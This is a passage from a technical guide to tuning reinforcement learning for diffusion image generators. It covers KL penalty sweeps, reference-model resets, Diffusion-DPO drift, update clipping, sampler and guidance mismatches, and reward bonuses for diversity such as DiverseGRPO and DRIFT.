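| β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

β = 0.04 cost the model more than half of its potential gain on the trained task. Yet removing the last 0.01 of penalty hardly helped with ten or eleven objects, although it raised accuracy on the trained range by 21 points. A light penalty was enough restraint to slow the task that training rewarded directly, but it didn't seem to limit how well the skill carried over. This is a comparison after a fixed number of steps, and Flow-GRPO's penalized GenEval run did reach the unpenalized score when it trained for longer. The penalty may therefore raise the cost of a skill more than it limits the skill itself.

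Searching for β multiplies the training time. He et al. report about 49 seconds per training step on eight A800 GPUs. At that speed, a 2,000-step run takes 27 hours, and trying five values of β takes 136 hours. A team with one machine might reasonably prefer a method that is less sensitive to β, even if more complicated.

A uniform penalty also applies to good and bad changes alike. It discourages a move from a toy bear to an animal whether or not people wanted the animal, just as it discourages a drift towards pale backgrounds. A team can raise β to stop the drift, but that also makes the improvement harder to achieve.

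He and colleagues add that the reference model is usually worse than the model the team hopes to train. The ratio of any two images in the target is

p\*(x₁) / p\*(x₂) = (p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂)) × exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β)

For a style that appears once in 10,000 images to make up half of them, its reward has to be higher than the reward for everything else by β × ln 9,999, or about 9.2β. At β = 0.1, the gap is 0.92, almost the whole range of a reward that runs from 0 to 1.

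Even a weak reference model is a source of variety for the tuned model. An untuned model with a wide range can be a useful reference even if many of its pictures are poor, while one that has already converged on glossy portraits will keep the new model close to that style. If a team can choose its reference, it should run the diversity tests on the candidates as well. When supervised fine-tuning has just taught a new look, the model from before that stage may be too different to use as the reference, because the penalty would work against the new look.

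### Penalizing only suspicious images

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks unreliable. It gives each image a suspicion score, which is the share of the batch the image beats on the training reward minus the average share it beats on two other scorers, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Suppose the training reward is text accuracy, and an image of a shop sign beats 95% of the batch on it but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward. Its suspicion score is 0.95 − 0.25, or 0.70. A sign that beats 95%, 80% and 90% on the same three measures scores 0.10.

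At the start of training, the KL penalty applies only to the 10% of images with the highest scores. This share grows by a tenth when the batch's average suspicion rises above its highest value in a recent window of 20, and shrinks by a tenth when the average falls below the lowest. Training can move the other images towards higher reward without a penalty.

GARDO deals with the weak reference by replacing it with a copy of the current model whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 steps at most. The full method also gives larger updates to good images that differ from the rest of their group, which changes the reward signal rather than the penalty. The table separates the two parts for the GenEval task. The unpenalized run and the run with a uniform penalty do not divide scores by their standard deviation. HPSv3 is a preference scorer that none of the runs trained on.

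| Run, 2,000 steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| β = 0.01 on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| Full GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

The gate and the resets recovered all the lost speed and about two thirds of the lost diversity. But this selective restraint did worse than the uniform penalty on both HPSv3 and diversity. The diversity bonus accounts for the rise from 20.0 to 25.0, but it uses the same DINOv3 distances as the final test, so an independent measure might show a smaller gain.

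The gate also depends on the biases of the two extra scorers. If the aesthetic predictor gives low scores to abstract or deliberately rough pictures, as audits of LAION's predictor suggest, GARDO will apply the KL penalty to those pictures when they score well on the training reward. A team that values such styles should check which pictures the gate selects before relying on it. It should also leave the two scorers out of its evaluation, because the method has already used them.

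Resetting the reference carries a less obvious risk. Suppose training fully reaches its target between resets. The first round multiplies each image's probability by exp(r/β), and the second round multiplies it by the same factor again. After n rounds, the result is

p_ref(x) × exp(n × r(x) / β) / Z

which is the target for a penalty of β/n. Five rounds at β = 0.1 end at the target for β = 0.02, so the three kinds of portrait would go from 48%, 30% and 22% after one round to 4%, 5% and 91% after five. Real training doesn't reach its target within 100 steps, so the effect is weaker, but a moving reference has no fixed limit on total drift. A team that uses one should keep measuring the distance from the original model, because the penalty in the training log starts again near zero at every reset.

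He and colleagues also tested DiffusionNFT, the alternative to GRPO that the Lens team used. With a uniform β of 0.04, GenEval accuracy reached 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, compared with 0.94 after 400 steps without a penalty. Diversity fell from 21.8 in the original model to about 13.8 in both penalized cases and 11.8 without a penalty. GARDO reached an accuracy of 0.95 in 400 steps, but its diversity was 14.6, so neither form of penalty came close to preserving the original diversity with this algorithm.

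### Changing β as the reward rises

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, also use a moving reference, but they warn that if it follows the model too closely, the model can drift and exploit flaws in the reward. They therefore add a penalty that keeps the model close to the original pretrained model throughout training. The penalty's strength adapts to the reward, leaving the model freer to learn early on and restraining it later, when further gains are more likely to come from exploiting those flaws.

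This schedule makes sense for a reward that people can game, such as a preference scorer that favors glossy images. It suits a skill that appears late less well, as new arrangements did in Zhang and Liu's run on position prompts. A penalty that became stronger after the early, easy gains could slow this later learning. A team using an adaptive penalty should therefore track results on its hardest prompts separately from the average.

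Zhu and colleagues also compare their tuned model with a guided version of the pretrained one. The tuned model trains and generates without guidance, so an unguided reference would pull it towards worse images than users normally see. But guidance reduces variety, so the guided reference pulls the model towards a narrower range of images. A guided reference therefore suits a service that needs reliable unguided images better than it suits a tool for exploration.

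### Running a sweep

A sweep should start from the closest published setup, including its sampler, noise level and treatment of rewards. With Flow-GRPO's code, 0.04 is a reasonable starting value for a rule-based reward and 0.01 for PickScore. The next step is to train short runs with no penalty and with a few values spaced by factors of about three, such as 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, keeping everything else the same, including the training seed. The unpenalized run is useful because it shows how fast the reward can rise and which faults the reward encourages.

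Each run should save checkpoints at regular intervals. For every checkpoint, the team records four things:

- the training reward on new prompts
- the KL divergence from the original model
- a quality score of a different kind from the reward
- the diversity of acceptable images on about 50 loose prompts, with eight seeds each.

It should compare the runs at the same reward and not after the same number of steps. In He and colleagues' GenEval results, for example, the penalized model was much more varied after 2,000 steps, but it was also 13 points less accurate. Suppose a team needs 85% of its images to be correct and gets these results, which are invented:

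| β | Steps to reach 85% | Diversity at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 900 | 0.29 |
| 0.03 | 1,700 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | not reached | – |

Here β = 0.01 is the best choice for most purposes, since tripling it nearly doubles the training time for a gain of 0.01 that could easily be noise. If diversity were 0.25 in every row, the penalty would only slow the run down, and the team could drop it and stop training earlier.

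Short runs favour skills that improve quickly, and some kinds of collapse appear late. The team should therefore continue the best two values to full length before choosing, and repeat the winner with another training seed if it can afford to. It also needs a new sweep, or at least a few check runs, after any change to the sampler, the reward, the score normalization or the reference model. A change in noise level alone can start from the formula above. (DPO also has a setting called β, but values from a GRPO sweep don't transfer to it.)

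### Signs of too much and too little

Liu and colleagues tune β so that the divergence from the reference model stays small and nearly constant during training. A flat KL curve is a useful pattern to look for, but it can also occur when the model isn't learning anything, so the team has to check the reward and the images as well.

| Sign | Likely problem | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The reward levels off far below the unpenalized run, and the KL curve is flat | Too much | Continue from the checkpoint with β = 0 for a short time |
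| The same seeds give almost the same images as before tuning, including the faults | Too much | Compare old and new images side by side |
| Easy prompts improve but prompts that always failed stay at zero | Perhaps too much, or too little training | Continue two runs, one with a lower β |
| The KL curve keeps climbing after the reward has levelled off | Too little | Look for changes that the reward doesn't measure |
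| Unrelated prompts acquire the same background, lighting or composition | Too little | View one image each from 50 different prompts |
| The reward rises while an unrelated quality score falls | Too little, or a faulty reward | Repeat from an earlier checkpoint with a higher β |
| Some prompts fall below the original model | Too little | List every loss of more than ten points |

If the reward starts to rise soon after the team sets β to zero, the penalty was keeping it from rising. If it doesn't, the cause is something else, such as the sampler or prompts whose images all score the same. Liu and colleagues found that a noise level of 0.1 also slowed learning, because the images in each group were too similar to learn much from.

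A run can show signs of both problems at once. The penalized GenEval checkpoint still drew purple bears as toys, and its correct images were much less varied than the original model's. Raising β would make the toy bears harder to change, and lowering it would risk pale backgrounds everywhere. When no single value of β fixes both problems, the team has to change the reward, the reference or the prompts.

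## Keeping the training run from breaking down

A checkpoint can produce varied images that are still unusable because they have six-fingered hands or a layer of fine grain. The loss or reward often keeps improving while these faults develop.

Before changing any training setting, a team should run the same prompts and seeds through the checkpoint from before the current stage to see whether the fault was already there. Krea 2, for example, tended to draw flat-colour backgrounds and border artifacts during pretraining. Lee and colleagues filtered out the images that caused them, using measures such as colour entropy and the share of pure black or white pixels. Filtering pretraining data would not have fixed the similar-looking pale backgrounds of the unpenalized Flow-GRPO model, because they came from reinforcement learning.

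### When preferred and rejected images both become less likely

DPO starts from the rearranged formula for the optimum of penalized training, r(x) = β ln(p(x) / p_ref(x)) + β ln Z. The difference in score between two images therefore depends only on how far the model has changed their probabilities, because β ln Z is the same for both. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

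loss = ln(1 + e^(−βm))

m = ln(p(x_w) / p_ref(x_w)) − ln(p(x_l) / p_ref(x_l))

Here x_w is the preferred image and x_l is the rejected one. At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

β determines how large the margin must be before the loss nearly disappears. At β = 1, a margin of 3 lowers the loss to 0.05. At β = 0.1, the same margin lowers it only to 0.55, and the model needs a margin of 30 to reach 0.05. A lower β therefore pushes the model further from the reference.

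The loss doesn't depend on how the model achieves the margin:

| Log-ratio, preferred image | Log-ratio, rejected image | Margin | Loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| +1 | −2 | +3 | 0.05 |
| −2 | −5 | +3 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the preferred image has become 2.7 times as likely as before. In the third, it has become 7.4 times less likely and the rejected image 148 times less likely, yet the loss is the same in both rows. Because probabilities add up to 1, the probability that both images lose in the third row goes to other images, which may be ones no annotator has compared.

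Diffusion models can't easily compute the probability of a finished image, so the usual version, Diffusion-DPO, uses denoising errors instead. As Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, the program adds noise to both images, and each log-ratio becomes the reference model's prediction error minus the tuned model's. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.20 on both images, and the tuned model's is 0.22 on the preferred image and 0.25 on the rejected one. The margin is −0.02 − (−0.05) = +0.03, so the loss falls even though the model has become worse at denoising both images. This is probably easier than reducing the error on the preferred image, since pretraining has already made the errors small, and they can rise much further than they can fall.

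Lee and colleagues saw both likelihoods fall with several mixes of preference data. They note that this would be fine if both images in a pair were worse than what the model currently draws, but in some pairs the preferred image is better. The resulting drift caused the late high-frequency artifacts in Krea 2 mentioned earlier, which were faults in the finest detail, such as grain or repeated texture.

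Their remedy is STPO, a variant of DPO that adds an auxiliary loss and modifies the original formula to reduce the divergence. They don't give either formula, the weight of the auxiliary loss or a comparison with ordinary DPO, so other teams can't reproduce STPO or tell how much it helped.

The margin alone won't show the problem, but a team can still catch it by plotting the errors on preferred and rejected images separately. If both errors climb, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint and raise β. It can also add the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image, which directly penalizes the rise in its error from 0.20 to 0.22. That loss needs a small weight, because a large one would turn the run into supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images and pull the model towards whatever look they share.

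Krea has since released Krea 3 and lists preference optimization and reinforcement learning among the subjects of its technical report. But Krea 3 edits existing images, and a good edit changes only what the user asked for. Variety between seeds therefore matters less than it does for Krea 2, and a recipe that works for one model may not suit the other. In the launch post collected in Releasebot's *Krea Release Notes* (2026), Krea calls training at 2K resolution one of the biggest wins of the cycle but does not compare it with training at lower resolution.

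### Updating the reference model in preference training

Kang and colleagues argued that Diffusion-DPO stays too close to the pretrained model to find better solutions. They let it explore by replacing the reference model with a copy of the current one every 16, 32 or 64 steps. "Exploration" here means moving the weights further from the pretrained model, not generating more varied images.

Without a limit, this can destroy the model. In the example above, a copy made when the errors are 0.22 and 0.25 resets the margin to zero and the loss to 0.69. Training might then bring the margin back to 0.03 by raising the errors to 0.24 and 0.30. After five such rounds, the errors would be 0.30 and 0.45.

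Kang and colleagues observed this kind of growth when they updated the reference model every 32 steps. Both the margin and the distance from the pretrained model kept increasing, and image quality fell. Shorter intervals made it worse. The researchers describe the result as a loss of the generative prior, which is what the model learned in pretraining about how images look. In earlier work on language models, updating the reference tended to bring the margin back towards zero and reduce over-optimization, so teams shouldn't borrow the technique for image generators without testing it.

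They limit how far the reference can move. During training, they use a few preferred images in the batch to estimate the KL divergence between the reference and the pretrained model. When the divergence passes a threshold, they freeze the reference and continue training against it. They set the threshold by experiment at 0.005 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.002 for the larger SDXL. These values depend on the model and on how they estimate the divergence, so another team would have to find its own, for example by running once without a limit and noting the divergence at which the images start to deteriorate.

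They combined this with extra training on the early denoising steps, where the preference signal was weakest. The table shows how often the full method's image scored higher than a competing method's for the same prompt and seed. All rows use prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set, and the average covers five automatic scorers.

| Base model and rival | PickScore | HPSv2 | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
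| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 75% | 71% | 67% |
| SD 1.5, fine-tuning on preferred images only | 72% | 50% | 56% |
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 68% | 74% | 61% |

The method clearly beats ordinary Diffusion-DPO, but its lead over supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images is much smaller. Much of that smaller lead comes from PickScore, which was trained on votes from the same project as the preference pairs. The scorers also rate one image at a time, so the win rates don't measure variety between seeds. For a team mainly worried about breaking the model, a fixed reference is the safer default, and supervised fine-tuning is a useful baseline to run first.

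### Structural errors that judges miss

Reinforcement learning has a different weakness, because it rewards any image the judge scores highly, even if the image is flawed. When Lee and colleagues optimized only for aesthetics and prompt-following, the model could learn to produce images that looked plausible at first glance but had extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted text. General-purpose vision-language judges often miss these faults, which people notice easily.

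Better prompt-following scores don't rule out visual defects. Krea 2's prompt reward splits each prompt into requirements that a judge can verify one by one. For "a woman waving from a balcony", the list might include a woman, a balcony and a raised hand. An image in which the raised hand has six fingers would still meet all three requirements.

Lee and colleagues therefore trained a separate reward model to detect structural errors. Suppose two images both follow the prompt, but the one with six fingers scores 0.8 for aesthetics and the correct one scores 0.7. Without an artifact reward, the six-fingered image gets the higher advantage. An artifact deduction of 0.05 wouldn't change that, but a deduction of 0.3 would. The deduction has to be larger than the typical gap in the other rewards, or training will continue to favour images with the error. Lee and colleagues don't say how they weighted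 their four rewards, or report artifact rates with and without the artifact reward.

Building such a detector probably requires human labels. Krea trained its data filters on labels from a vision-language model, but doing that here is risky because such models tend to miss these errors. A team could start with the images its reviewers marked while measuring the artifact rate, then add new failures as training produces them.

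A reward that penalizes artifacts can also reduce variety. A generator can most easily avoid malformed hands by hiding hands in pockets or cropping them out, and garbled text by writing a short word in large letters. The artifact detector may also penalize a Cubist face for its misplaced eyes. A team should count how often hands appear before and after training, and run the detector on good images in unusual styles. If it flags many of them, the team can switch it off for prompts that ask for those styles.

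### Updates that go too far

Generating images is the most compute-intensive part of reinforcement learning, so a program usually generates one batch and makes several updates from it. After the first update, the model differs from the one that generated the images, so later updates rely on increasingly outdated data.

Ping and colleagues prove a bound that shows why large changes are risky. The true improvement in average reward is at least the improvement estimated from the old images, minus

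2R × (K − 1)(K − 2) × D²

where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value, K − 1 is the number of denoising steps, and D is the largest total variation distance between the old and new models at any step. (Total variation is the biggest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes.) With ten steps and a maximum reward of 1, the deduction is 180D². It is 0.018 when D is 0.01. When D is 0.1, it is 1.8, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement.

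Flow-GRPO uses clipping to limit how far the new model moves from the old one. For each denoising step, it computes the ratio of the new model's probability for that step to the old model's. If the image scored above average and the ratio has risen past an upper limit, the step contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if the image scored below average and the ratio has fallen past a lower limit.

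This ratio is a noisy measure of how far the model has moved. If the KL divergence between the old and new models at a step is D_KL, the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve with mean −D_KL and variance 2D_KL. With limits of 0.9 and 1.1, chosen for illustration, the ratios fall as follows:

| KL divergence at the step | Ratio below 0.9 | Between the limits | Ratio above 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
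| 0.005 | 16% | 68% | 16% |
| 0.125 | 52% | 15% | 33% |

Every sample in a row comes from the same change to the model, but random noise determines which ones the rule clips. The rule also becomes lopsided as the model moves. In the second row, where the model has already moved a long way, it would stop about half of the updates from below-average images but only a third of those that make above-average images more likely.

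Ping and colleagues' Flow-DPPO uses the KL divergence itself, which depends only on quantities that training has already computed. It blocks an update only if the divergence exceeds a limit and the update would move the model further from its previous version. When Ping and colleagues blocked all updates from samples beyond the limit, regardless of direction, training collapsed because those samples could no longer pull the model back.

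Flow-DPPO was tested on SD3.5-M with two limits. The looser one, 10⁻⁵, made training less stable and gave a worse final result. The tighter one, 10⁻⁷, slowed learning at first but ended slightly ahead. Flow-DPPO also kept improving when each batch was used for two rounds of updates, while Flow-GRPO levelled off or got worse.

A simpler repair may be enough for some models. GRPO-Guard keeps the clipping rule but re-centres the ratios to correct their drift below 1. These are the GenEval2 scores after training on several rewards:

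| Base model | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | Flow-DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | 39.9 | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| FLUX.2 klein 9B | 46.8 | 49.0 | 57.7 |

On SD3.5-M, re-centring accounts for nearly all the gain, while on FLUX.2 the divergence limit adds much more. But limiting each update doesn't limit how far the model moves over thousands of updates, so neither method replaces a KL penalty. When Ping and colleagues trained on GenEval2 alone, scores on unrelated prompts rose at first and then declined with every method, though they declined less with Flow-DPPO. A team should therefore track scores on unrelated prompts throughout the run and keep a checkpoint from before the decline.

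Teams that can't change their training code can lower the learning rate and use each batch only once. They should also make it possible to replay the data. Lee and colleagues shuffle their training data in advance so that they can rerun it in the same order and find the sample behind a sudden spike in the loss. The optimizer can also cause spikes. In Krea's pretraining experiments, the Muon optimizer often caused them until the team stopped using it on the network's first and last linear layers.

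### Training with noise and generating without it

Reinforcement learning uses a sampler that adds noise at every denoising step, but most users generate images with a deterministic one. Both samplers would produce the same distribution of images if the network's predictions were perfect. A tuned network's predictions are imperfect, so an improvement measured during training may shrink without the added noise.

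In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues measured this gap on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They used DDPO, an older method that also reinforces the denoising steps behind high-scoring images. Their noise setting η is 0 for deterministic sampling and 1 for the standard noisy sampler. The table shows each tuned model's gain over the untuned model on the reward used to train it.

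| Training reward | η in training | Gain with noise | Gain without noise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.0 | 0.598 | 0.517 | 86% |
| ImageReward | 1.2 | 0.711 | 0.595 | 84% |
| ImageReward | 1.5 | 0.587 | 0.451 | 77% |
| PickScore | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 71% |
| PickScore | 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 75% |
| PickScore | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 61% |

Most of the improvement remains when images are sampled without noise, and a little extra noise during training helps. At η = 1.5, the PickScore model has the largest gain with noise but the smallest without it, so a team that watched only the training reward would pick the wrong setting. The differences between η = 1.0 and 1.2 are small enough that another training run could reverse them. Sheng and colleagues also report that the gap between noisy and deterministic sampling narrows during training, and that deterministic sampling often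 does better with few denoising steps, so the noisy sampler won't always score higher.

Their general bound on the gap grows in proportion to η and stops applying when η is too large, which agrees with their observation that very noisy training damages the images. Too little noise slows learning, as it did with Flow-GRPO. η isn't on the same scale as Flow-GRPO's noise level, so the value 1.2 doesn't transfer.

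A team should test every saved checkpoint by generating images with the sampler and number of steps that users will have. It should measure diversity as well as reward in these tests, since Sheng and colleagues' results cover only scores for single images. If the reward rises in training but not in these tests, the next run should use less noise.

### Guidance in training and in use

Guidance can cause a similar mismatch inside the training loop if a program uses it when generating the images but not when computing the update, or the reverse. For example, if the program generates images with a guidance strength of 4.5 but computes the new probabilities from unguided predictions, the ratio between new and old probabilities reflects guidance as well as training, so clipping depends on both.

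Computing the ratios before the first update exposes this error. The old and new models are identical at that point, so every ratio should be 1, apart from rounding. If the ratios differ noticeably from 1, some setting differs between generation and training.

Lee and colleagues found it important to keep the two aligned, and did so by leaving guidance out of both, which also saves computation. Training with guidance may also move the model further from its pretrained version. In Ping and colleagues' tests on FLUX.2, Flow-GRPO ended at a divergence of 0.00136 from the pretrained model with guidance and less than 0.0008 without it.

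Users can still turn guidance on after a model is trained without it, and Lee and colleagues say this can improve quality further. But the tuned model already follows prompts more closely, so the old guidance strength may now be too high. It could produce harsh colours and reduce the variety the model is still capable of. A team should test several strengths on each candidate checkpoint, starting from no guidance, and choose the lowest one that meets its reliability target.

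### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fault is already present before tuning | Pretraining or fine-tuning data | Filter the images that cause it |
| Fine grain or repeated texture appears late in preference training while the loss improves | Preferred and rejected images are both becoming less likely | Return to an earlier checkpoint, raise β, or add a small denoising loss on preferred images |
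| Image quality falls after repeated reference updates | The reference has moved too far from the pretrained model | Freeze it at a divergence limit, or go back to a fixed reference |
| Extra fingers or garbled text increase as the reward rises | The judges miss structural errors | Add an artifact reward, and check that hands and text don't disappear |
| The reward levels off or drops when each batch serves for several updates | Updates are too large for outdated data | Use each batch once, lower the learning rate, or limit the divergence |
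| Scores on unrelated prompts rise and then fall | The model is overfitting the training reward | Keep the checkpoint from before the fall |
| Training images score well but users' images don't | The samplers or step counts differ | Test with the users' settings, and train with less noise |
| Probability ratios differ from 1 before the first update | Generation and training use different settings | Make guidance, sampler and precision match |
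| Colours become harsh when guidance is on | The guidance strength suited the old model | Test lower strengths |

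## Changing the reward so that diversity counts

A KL penalty and smaller updates can slow the loss of variety, but neither gives a varied set of images a higher reward than a repetitive one. If the reward scores each image separately, a batch of copies of the best image scores at least as high as any other batch. For variety to count, the reward for an image has to depend on the other images the model generates.

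Variety within a single picture is easier to reward. Liu, He and Li's survey of GRPO methods describes DisCo, which compares every pair of faces in a group portrait and penalizes similar ones. The model tuned with DisCo scored 98.6% on a measure of unique faces, compared with less than 50% for the untuned model. But a reward like this doesn't encourage variety from one portrait to the next.

Researchers have changed the reward in several ways. D²-Align corrects the scorer's bias but still scores images one at a time. DiverseGRPO and DRIFT add a bonus for images that differ from the rest of their group. MultiMaxPO rewards a set of images for covering a list of named alternatives, and distribution-wise rewards compare thousands of generated images with real ones.

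### Correcting the scorer's taste

HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the cosine between its embedding and the prompt's. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowers the score of a glossy image, as described earlier, but finding such words by hand is slow. Chen and colleagues instead learn a vector b that shifts the prompt's embedding e:

e₊ = normalize(e + b)

e₋ = normalize(e − b)

ẽ = e₋ + ω (e₊ − e₋)

corrected score = cos(image embedding, ẽ)

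They set ω to 1.5. With this value, when b is small and at right angles to e, ẽ is close to e + 2b, so an image's score rises by roughly twice the overlap between its embedding and b. The same b applies to every prompt.

Training has two stages. The first freezes the generator and adjusts b for up to 3,000 steps to make the generator's own images score as high as possible. The second freezes b and trains the generator for 20 steps, following the gradient of the corrected score.

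The training of b doesn't involve gloss or variety, so it is unclear why this should reduce gloss. The reason may be that b gives extra credit to whatever the untuned generator already draws, which leaves less to gain by moving towards the look the scorer rates highest. If so, the correction works somewhat like a KL penalty built into the reward.

The fairest comparison is with SRPO, which also follows the reward's gradient for 20 steps. Both methods trained FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1.

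| Measure | Untuned | SRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1, the training reward | 0.310 | 0.296 | 0.343 |
| ImageReward | 1.670 | 1.533 | 1.771 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.623 | 0.636 |
| Face similarity (lower is better) | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.251 |
| Style | 0.179 | 0.234 | 0.253 |
| Layout | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| Tone | 0.408 | 0.352 | 0.412 |

D²-Align raised the reward and improved all four DivGenBench measures. However, its reward gain was about 58% of what Flow-GRPO achieved in 300 steps, and its GenEval accuracy fell slightly. When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP score for prompt-following to the reward, GenEval accuracy recovered to 0.660, but HPS-v2.1 ended at 0.314, hardly above the untuned model's score.

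People also preferred D²-Align's images. In the study of single images, 20 participants chose among five models and picked D²-Align's image as the best overall 48.2% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. Its lead was largest for detail, where they chose it 61.7% of the time, and smallest for colour, at 29.0%. In the study of image sets, participants chose it for variety of style 37.3% of the time, compared with about 23% for SRPO. These are the only human evaluations of any method in this section, and D²-Align's developers ran them.

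The improvement is mostly in variety across prompts, since three of the four DivGenBench measures compare images from different prompts. The corrected score still ranks one image highest for each prompt, so we should expect longer training to make images from different seeds more alike again. D²-Align is therefore better suited to a team whose images all share an unwanted look than to one whose seeds all give the same composition.

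### A bonus for small clusters

Liu, Huang and colleagues designed DiverseGRPO to reward differences between seeds directly. For each prompt, the program measures the DreamSim distance between every pair of images and groups similar ones by spectral clustering, which looks for tightly connected groups in a network of similarities. Each image then receives

total reward = score + 0.7 × √(N / n)

where N is the number of images for the prompt and n is the number in the image's own cluster.

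Suppose a group of eight images contains six orange skulls that each score 22.4 and two woodcuts that each score 22.0. These scores are invented but use PickScore's original scale.

| Image | Score | Advantage without bonus | Bonus | Total | Advantage with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each orange skull | 22.4 | +0.58 | 0.81 | 23.21 | −0.58 |
| Each woodcut | 22.0 | −1.73 | 1.40 | 23.40 | +1.73 |

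Adding the bonus reverses the update, which then pushes towards woodcuts as strongly as it pushed away from them before. This happens whenever the gap in score is smaller than 0.59, the difference between the bonuses. With a larger gap, the bonus has no effect in this simplified case, because GRPO rescales the totals to the same two advantages as before.

The advantage that the bonus gives woodcuts also shrinks as they become more common. Once three of the eight images are woodcuts, the two bonuses differ by only 0.26, less than the 0.4 gap in score, so the update favours orange skulls again. The mix should therefore settle at between two and three woodcuts in eight, slightly lowering the average score. A KL penalty, by contrast, only pulls the model back towards whatever mix the reference had. However, the bonus can't reward woodcuts if none appear in the group.

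The effect of the 0.7 weight depends on the scale of the scores. Some code divides PickScore by about 26, which turns the gap of 0.4 into 0.015. A bonus gap of 0.59 would then outweigh almost any difference in quality. A team should compare the bonus with the typical spread of scores within a group before copying the weight.

DiverseGRPO's other change is to the KL penalty, which is normally weakest in the early denoising steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues stop dividing it by the noise variance in the first four steps and remove it from later ones. With the Flow-GRPO sampler, the new penalty at each step works out at

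(Δt² / 2) × (1 + a² / 2)² × ‖v − v_ref‖²

The factor (1 − t)/t from the earlier formula no longer appears. For steps of equal length, the same change in velocity now incurs the same penalty at each of the first four steps.

In the DiverseGRPO paper's own tests, SD3.5-M tuned on PickScore reached an average DreamSim distance of 0.152, up 19% from 0.128 with Flow-GRPO. PickScore also rose very slightly, so the added diversity didn't lower the reward. The gain in diversity was 14% with FLUX.1-dev, and also with SD3.5-M tuned on another scorer, HPSv3. All of these results rest on automatic scores. The tests also ran Flow-GRPO without its KL penalty, because the penalty slowed learning, so they don't show that DiverseGRPO does better than Flow-GRPO with a well-chosen KL weight β.

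### A bonus for distance from the group

DRIFT, from Liu, Li and colleagues, avoids clustering. An image's diversity d is its average squared DreamSim distance from the other images in its group. The method formally pays a bonus at every denoising step, equal to the change in d since the previous step. When the steps are added up, the intermediate terms cancel:

(d₁ − d₀) + (d₂ − d₁) + … + (d_T − d_{T−1}) = d_T − d₀

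Here d₀, the value for the initial noise, counts as zero, and d_T is the value for the finished image. The program therefore only needs to compare finished images. (The full formula also includes a discount factor.)

A bonus of this kind changes what training aims for, although Liu, Li and colleagues present a proof that it leaves the best policy unchanged and so can't lead the model away from the original task. The proof relies on a classical result that requires the bonus term to be the same for every final state, usually zero, but here the term varies with the finished image. Suppose one image scores 0.90 with a diversity bonus of 0.1, and another scores 0.80 with a bonus of 0.3. The second image has the higher total, although its original reward is lower. If the bonus didn't change the aim of training, it would be of little use for preserving variety.

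Two safeguards limit the bonus. The program caps d at 1, so that an extreme outlier can't earn an unlimited amount. It also computes separate advantages for quality and diversity, then adds them:

total advantage = quality advantage + λ × diversity advantage

with λ at 0.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.6 for SD3.5-M. This removes the problem of scale that affects DiverseGRPO's weight.

In the group of six orange skulls and two woodcuts, suppose the squared distance is 0.1 between images of the same kind and 0.7 between images of different kinds. The diversity of each orange skull is then 0.27 and that of each woodcut is 0.61. Their diversity advantages are −0.58 and +1.73, the opposites of their quality advantages. With λ = 0.5, the total advantage is +0.29 for each skull and −0.87 for each woodcut. DRIFT halves the push against the woodcuts, whereas DiverseGRPO reversed it. In real groups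 the scores also vary within each kind, which weakens the quality signal between kinds, so the diversity bonus outweighs it more often.

DRIFT also adds a little random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early denoising steps. In addition, it generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on the half that lie closest together, which keeps outliers with unusual scores from dominating the update. In the skull example, this selection would often leave out the woodcuts, so training would neither reward nor discourage them.

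On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on 8 images selected from 16 gave a DreamSim distance of 0.582 and a normalized reward of 0.730, compared with 0.468 and 0.536 for training on all 16. Generating 16 images and selecting 8 made each training epoch 28% longer than generating only 8. Pro-GRPO, another method in Liu, He and Li's survey, also generates extra images but keeps a diverse selection, because the model learns little from a group with nearly equal scores. Because the two methods select images in opposite ways, a team should test the selection step separately from the diversity bonus. In DRIFT's ablation, the bonus by itself raised the DreamSim distance by 50%, compared with 24% for selection and 9% for prompt noise.

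### How much variety the bonuses recover

Liu, Li and colleagues also ran DiverseGRPO, so the methods can be compared directly at roughly equal reward. The table shows what share of the distance lost under plain GRPO each method recovered. The programs use DreamSim, but not the CLIP distance, in training.

| Model and reward | DiverseGRPO, DreamSim | DiverseGRPO, CLIP | DRIFT, DreamSim | DRIFT, CLIP |
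|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 19% | 9% | 52% | 20% |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 20% | 10% | 46% | 21% |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 23% | 14% | 34% | 23% |
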